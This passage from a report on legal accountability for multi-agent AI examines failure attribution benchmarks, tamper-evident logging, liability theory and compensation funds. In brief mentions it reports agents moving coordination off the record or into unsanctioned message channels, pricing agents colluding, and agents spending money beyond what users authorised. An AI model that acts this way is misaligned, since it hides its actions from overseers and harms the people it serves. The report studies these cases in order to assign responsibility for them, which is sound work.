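- Nobody steals the signing keys.

The assumption about influence is the most likely to fail. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, about 16% of the responsibility could no longer be traced, though no innocent agent got extra blame. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents left messages for one another through a channel that OpenAI hadn't set up. Agents can also cause harm together without sending messages. The pricing programs that learned to collude reacted only to each other's prices, and the agents that overloaded the hospital's booking server never communicated. Audita also requires the harm to happen at a definite moment, which excludes a slow rise in prices or a disparity in hiring.

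### Finding the mistake in an ordinary log

Without signatures or exact replay, an investigator has to read an ordinary log. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests how well software can do this on 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, the software must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The best early methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found the right agent in about 64% of the runs and the right step in about 47%. Its method checks selected handoffs to see whether the receiving agent misused correct information or repeated another agent's mistake. This would help distinguish company B's agent, which misread the invoice, from company C's, which paid the amount passed to it.

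Part of the progress comes from better models, but the layout of the log matters too. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on the part of the benchmark with automatically assembled teams. Claude Sonnet 4 found the decisive step in 21% of runs when it read the raw log, and in 48% when the researchers simply grouped each agent's consecutive steps together. The same change improved the newer Opus 5 only from 46% to 49%. A logging law that required a standard layout would therefore make the records more useful to weaker models, with little extra effort.

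Scores like these can mislead. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their own data. People who build such tests often label the last step as decisive when an agent gives up. When Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 had a decisive step they could confirm, and on those the rule did little better than chance. Several published systems have still made real progress, clearly beating simple guessing on other tests.

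Failures are harder to trace in teams of agents than in single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its evaluation on a successor to Who&When because software already traces nearly all of those failures correctly. For teams, a method that finds the right step less than half the time can't by itself prove a claim on the balance of probabilities, but it can show a human expert where to look. The benchmark also assumes that each failure has one culprit, whereas the bakery example has three.

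### When the suspects write the log

Sardianos and colleagues note that the companies and agents under suspicion usually produce the evidence. A signature can prove that nobody altered a log entry, but not that the log is complete or that an agent's explanation of its own behavior is true.

HANSARD, a proposed system, would put recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message, writes to memory or delegates work. Each recorder would number its entries, so a log that runs 41, 42, 44 would reveal a deletion. Like Audita, HANSARD would miss anything that bypassed its recorders.

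The harm may also be divided among so many agents that none appears to matter. Sardianos and colleagues call this "attribution laundering" when someone does it deliberately. Suppose ten agents each send 200 requests a second to the booking server, which crashes above 1,000. Without any one agent, the server would still receive 1,800 requests a second and crash, so no agent is a but-for cause. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/5, because four others would have to stop before its requests became decisive. If 1,000 agents each send two requests a second, the degree falls to 1/500.

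HANSARD would flag this with a measure of how much of the harm came from the combination:

interaction measure = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all the agents

Here, an effect is the drop in the probability of harm when agents are removed. For the ten agents, the measure is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, so the harm came entirely from the combination. In the bakery case, if removing any one agent would have stopped the payment, it is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A result near 1 is a reason for a court not to conclude that nobody caused the harm just because each agent looks harmless alone. However, backup agents that a company installs for reliability produce the same pattern, and no one has worked out what score should raise suspicion. Nobody has yet tested the HANSARD design in operation either.

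Sardianos and colleagues would require a replay and matching records from independent organizations before investigators could name a responsible party. This is a sensible precaution against a forged log that frames someone else, but it is too strict when a company's own log incriminates that company. It would also reward the other companies in a chain for keeping no records.

### The Accountability Horizon

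Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that beyond a certain level of AI autonomy no record can solve the problem. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among the people and AI agents in a system:

- only those who contributed causally bear responsibility;
- nobody's share exceeds the probability they could have assigned to the outcome when they acted;
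- someone bears more than a trivial share;
- the shares add up to 1.

Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which multiplies how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop. In the model, nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest such loop has n members, their shares can total at most n(1 − Λ), and the total has to reach 1:

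n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, so Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one of the paper's examples, a trading system with a Λ of 0.621, the members can bear up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137 of the responsibility, which is more than the total of 1 to be assigned. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can bear only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that society must then reduce the agents' autonomy, stop tying responsibility to individual causation and foresight, or accept that some responsibility will remain unassigned. Audits help only if they make the agents more predictable, which in this model means less autonomous.

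The arithmetic is correct, but the cap on each share describes the law poorly. A driver who runs a red light might have a 1% chance of hitting someone. If he does hit someone, the cap limits his responsibility to 1% and assigns the other 99% to nobody, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that systems without such loops can always meet the four requirements. The proof assumes that everyone's predicted probabilities add up to at least 1, which is not true in this example.

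A court would instead ask whether the driver should have foreseen this kind of accident and, if so, make him pay for all of it. Strict liability and joint and several liability don't fit the cap either. The law also holds only the people and companies behind an AI agent liable, not the agent itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible as a whole. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated systems, but they say this confirms only that the model is consistent, not that real systems fit it.

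In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid the impossibility by letting individual shares total less than 1. They assign the remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or compensation, but didn't. In the trading example, the missing tenth would go to such an institution, if one had the power to act.

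### Where did the agent leave the task?

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to use logs to find where an agent departed from what someone had authorized. Yao distinguishes between using AI as a simple tool, planning together with it, and "autonomous drift," in which the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it. A court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
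2. Do the logged subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was the step high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected someone else, and did the agent take it without asking?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asks an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he sleeps, the agent agrees to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The log would connect the sponsorship to his goal, so this is a badly chosen method rather than drift. Yao compares the man to someone who hires an independent contractor, so responsibility would fall mainly on the company that let the agent make large commitments without confirmation, unless the man had knowingly given it blanket authority to pay. In a case of drift, the user would owe nothing and the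 developer would face strict product liability.

The comparison with a contractor explains why the user might escape liability, but not why the developer should pay. An agent can't be sued the way a human contractor can, so Yao has to substitute the developer. Holding the developer liable may be good policy, but it goes beyond the existing rule.

The four questions work well for company A's agent, which had a $1,000 limit, but are harder to apply to company B's agent, whose instructions came from another agent. A court could repeat the questions at every handoff and treat the previous agent's instruction as the goal, but this works only if agents pass on the limits of their authority along with their instructions. Yao accepts that chains of agents will complicate the evidence.

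When logs are missing, Yao would let courts infer that they would have counted against the company that controlled the logging, or make that company disprove the claim. The EU similarly presumes that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence. Yao's approach would help the bakery more than HANSARD's requirement of independent confirmation, because a company could no longer gain by keeping bad records.

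### What a complete record costs

The United States has built a nearly complete record of its stock market. After the Flash Crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered exchanges and brokers to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order for listed shares and options from when a customer places it until someone fills or cancels it. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but the system was not fully running until 2024. By then it cost nearly $250 million a year to operate, several times the SEC's 2016 estimate. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

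After GameStop's share price soared in January 2021, SEC staff used trading records to check whether the rise came from investors who had bet against the company buying shares to limit their losses, as many people believed. They found that these purchases were a small fraction of the total. In 2022 the SEC used the audit trail to pursue an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of a large investment firm's orders.

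But the audit trail doesn't cover futures, which the selling program in the Flash Crash sold. Even a very expensive record can miss the place where a harm begins. A list of orders also doesn't show why a program placed them or whether its owner had been careless.

A similar record for AI agents would be harder to build. Brokers are licensed and must report in a standard format or risk fines. No common authority oversees agents that meet on the open internet, as Reid and colleagues note. Starting with payments, medicine and critical infrastructure would be more practical, because regulators already supervise many of the companies in those fields.

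Privacy would also be a bigger problem for agents' logs than for the audit trail, because the logs can contain medical symptoms, private messages and business negotiations. In February 2025, after years of objections, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual investors' names, addresses and birth years to the audit trail. Sardianos and colleagues suggest that each organization publish only the codes that seal its logs and disclose the contents under legal process. The codes would prove that a disclosed log is the original, and storing them for years costs little.

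Handoff records and seals can't restore a deleted log. The EU AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but product liability claims can remain possible for ten years or longer. Keeping every full log for ten years would protect future claimants, but it would also expose everyone else's data to theft for that long. A narrower rule could require companies to preserve the full log once someone reports a harm, and otherwise keep only handoff records and seals.

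Sealing a log protects trade secrets only until a dispute begins. To test whether an agent caused a harm, an expert may need to replay the incident on the company's model. A court could appoint a neutral expert to do this on the company's computers and report only the results. But the claimant would then have to accept findings that her own expert couldn't check.

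## Compensation funds and insurance that pay without a finding of fault

A no-fault compensation fund could pay a claimant who can't prove which company's AI agent harmed her, perhaps because she can't get the logs or can't afford an expert to read them. The fund's staff would mainly check whether it covers that kind of loss, rather than decide, as a court would, who caused the loss and whether they should answer for it. The businesses that create the risk usually all pay into the fund. The United States has had such schemes for decades, including one that covers thousands of separate vaccine injuries and another designed to cover a single large nuclear accident.

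### The vaccine program

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and a court officer called a special master decides it. The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

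The petitioner must still show that a vaccine caused her injury, but the law presumes this if her injury matches an entry in the Vaccine Injury Table. The table covers 16 types of vaccine and lists injuries for each, along with the period in which symptoms must begin. For example, it lists a severe allergic reaction that begins within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. When the presumption applies, the government can win only by proving that something else probably caused the injury. For an injury that isn't in the table, the petitioner needs a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes even this route as much less burdensome than an ordinary lawsuit.

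A tax of $0.75 on each vaccine dose pays for the awards, which cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. The estate of someone who dies receives $250,000. The fund also pays petitioners' lawyers, even when a claim fails, if it was reasonable and made in good faith.

HRSA, the federal health agency that reviews the medical records, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the program had compensated 13,310 petitions and dismissed 13,360 by August 1, 2026. Petitioners had received $5.02 billion, an average of about $378,000 per award. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government hasn't concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The tax can be small because injuries are rare. From 2006 to 2024, manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses and the fund paid out about $3.7 billion, or 66 cents a dose.

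In return, nobody can sue manufacturers for more than $1,000 without first going through the program, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over that injury.

Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but they take two to three years on average. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the law allows only eight special masters. Petitioners may leave and sue after 240 days, and a growing number do. One special master noted that a single attorney had filed and withdrawn about 320 cases. Lawyers' fees and costs grew from about 9% of the fund's spending in 2015 to 31% in 2025.

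The table is also open to political pressure. Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how the government added shoulder injuries from the injection itself in 2017, issued a rule removing them in January 2021, and later rescinded that rule. News reports have speculated that the current secretary may try to add autism.

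A separate federal fund handles injuries from COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency measures. Claimants generally have one year to file and must supply "compelling" scientific evidence of causation unless the fund's injury table covers their injury. By June 2026, the fund had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). A fund that doesn't require proof of fault can still reject nearly all claims if causation is hard to prove.

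### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. The plant's owner must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If the damage were $5 billion, the 95 reactors would each owe about $47 million. In an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," operators must waive their defenses, so victims need to prove only causation and the amount of their loss.

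The act also caps liability. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. An accident that did $50 billion of damage would exhaust the pool and leave about two-thirds of the loss unpaid, and the victims would depend on Congress for the rest. No American accident has gone beyond the first layer.

Henson would apply both layers to AI. But the second layer depends on having many members. If only five frontier developers belonged, each would need to contribute about $3.1 billion to match the nuclear pool. A flaw in one reactor also rarely damages the others, whereas several developers' models might fail in the same way at once, leaving every member with its own victims to pay.

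### What a table of AI losses would need

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares three responses to harm from AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity for developers that accept audits or disclose more, and the "net" is a no-fault fund. The net would need a schedule of covered losses, such as unauthorized payments and business disruption. A first version might look like this:

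| Loss | What the claimant shows | Time limit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent spends more than its owner allowed | The limit and a bank record | Report within 60 days | The money the owner can't recover |
| An agent deletes data | The agent's account made the deletion | Report within 60 days | The cost of restoring the data |
| An app recommends an overdose | A screenshot and medical records | Symptoms within 24 hours | Medical costs and lost earnings |
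| Agents' requests crash a server | Traffic above the server's limit, mostly from agents | Crash during the surge | A fixed sum per hour |

The bakery owner would get her $7,020 back without anyone first working out which of the three companies' agents was to blame. The hospital would be eligible even if ten agents had each sent 200 requests a second and none was a but-for cause of the crash. A fund handles interaction harms like these best, because the loss is clear and only the responsibility is disputed.

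Each entry on a fund's list should be a loss that AI causes more often than everything else combined. Few things besides a vaccine cause a severe allergic reaction soon after an injection, but clinicians missed strokes long before AI. In the example of the triage tool that raised missed strokes from 1,000 to 1,600, listing "missed stroke" would make the fund pay $160 million when the tool caused $60 million of harm. Paying each patient 37.5% of their loss would correct the total, but someone would have to recalculate the percentage whenever the developer changed the model.

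Haykel's main practical worry is the lack of data for setting payouts and contributions. He suggests a federal program for reporting AI incidents and pilot funds in narrow fields, such as one that covers unauthorized payments by financial agents above a minimum amount. That minimum would probably exclude one of his examples, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 on eggs without the user's permission.

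Other interaction harms still wouldn't qualify, including overcharges by pricing programs that stopped competing, rejections by employers that share a hiring tool, and a badly divided computing budget. A fund can pay when no one knows who caused the harm, but only if each victim's loss is known.

### What to charge for

A levy could depend on revenue, computing power or usage. The choice matters a great deal if the most dangerous company is a small one. Consider a fund that needs $100 million a year from three companies:

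| Company | Share of revenue | Share of computing | Share of agent transactions | Share of covered losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 5% | 2% | 20% | 50% |

Company C causes half the losses but would pay only $5 million under a revenue levy and $2 million under a computing levy. It would pay $20 million under a usage levy, which is closer to its share of the losses but still too little.

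Usage is also the closest equivalent to a dose of vaccine. If agents make 2 billion purchases a year, one in 100,000 goes wrong and the average loss is $300, the losses come to $6 million a year. Adding 20% for administration gives a levy of 0.36 cents per purchase. If one in 10,000 goes wrong instead, the fund runs out of money in little more than a month. A fund can't easily collect this kind of levy on models that people download and run themselves, because nobody counts their use and the developer may earn nothing from it. Other companies would have to pay for the harm those models cause, or the fund would have to turn the victims away.

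Participation would probably have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest developers would leave a voluntary fund. If three members have expected losses of $1 million, $4 million and $10 million, an equal levy would be $5 million each. The first company would be better off leaving, which would raise the levy to $7 million each for the other two, and then the second would leave too.

### Companies that can't pay

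Strict liability, such as the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, gives a company a reason to prevent losses only up to the amount it could pay. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $200 million in assets has an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. A $20 million precaution would halve that chance and prevent $50 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than its $200 million, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $1 million, and it doesn't take the precaution.

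Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the company must insure the full $10 billion and the insurer prices the risk accurately, taking the precaution lowers the premium by at least $50 million, enough to cover its cost. With only $1 billion of cover, the premium falls by about $5 million and the company still doesn't take the precaution. An insurer must also be willing to sell the policy and able to check that the precaution is in place.

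### Insurers are retreating

Many American insurers base their business liability policies on standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

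- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

More insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use forms that exclude AI, though a filing doesn't show how many customers will lose cover. By August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement product from a state-licensed insurer, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute, a think tank warned in September (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

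If a policy excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer and its customer must argue over whether the AI caused the loss, a question that a no-fault fund avoids. Nick Studer, who runs the risk business at the insurance broker Marsh, said that where AI only changes an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways." *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions and said there had been very few claims so far. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in opposing exclusions, but Studer's point about causation is sound.

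Even when claims are rare, an insurer may have to charge much more if one failure could affect all its customers at once. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year, the insurer expects $10 million in annual claims, and claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If the customers all depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to cover a very bad year, and holding capital costs 5% annually. The premium is then about $11,000 per customer in the first case, which requires $20 million of capital, and about $60,000 in the second, which requires $1 billion, even though each customer's chance of a loss is the same.

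An insurer can't necessarily make its customers' risks independent by choosing customers that use different AI companies, because those companies' systems can make the same errors. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn in their research that losses can spread even where providers differ (Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). The broker Aon has also warned insurers about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia (2026), in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

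*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build an AI insurance market in the United States, with the aim of speeding up AI adoption. Such a market could still leave some people harmed by AI without compensation, because liability insurance ordinarily pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible.

### Would companies become careless?

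The main objection to a fund is that pooling weakens each company's reason to take care. Haykel expects some developers to underinvest in safety if a shared fund pays for their failures. This objection applies to both older schemes, because the vaccine tax is the same for a safer vaccine as for a riskier one, and the nuclear assessment doesn't depend on a reactor's safety record. But vaccines go through years of trials before sale and a regulator inspects nuclear plants, so neither industry relies on liability alone. Nuclear operators also have a stake in one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects its members' plants.

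One answer is to base the levy on risk. Company C in the example would pay $50 million if the fund charged each company for its share of past losses. Charging for past losses works for frequent, small losses like mistaken payments but works badly for disasters, because a company with a 1% annual chance of causing one has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. For disasters, the fund would have to charge according to precautions it can inspect, such as whether a company monitors its agents during tests.

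The fund could also pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund does this when the party responsible for a spill can't or won't pay. An AI fund could pay the bakery owner and then pursue the three companies. Like a class action, it could spread the cost of experts over thousands of small claims. Haykel thinks a hybrid like this may be more practical than a fund that replaces liability. Another model is no-fault car insurance, which twelve states use and which reserves lawsuits for the most serious injuries.

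A fund can recover money from companies only if they remain liable, so recovery conflicts with a vaccine-style shield. Haykel suggests that developers might earn immunity by accepting outside audits and joining a fund, but the fund would then have nobody to pursue when an audited agent failed. The fund also recovers nothing if every company took reasonable care and no strict liability rule applies, as may happen when many ordinary agents overload a server together. The levy is then the only financial incentive left, and a levy that rose with traffic at busy times would give each company a reason to send fewer requests.
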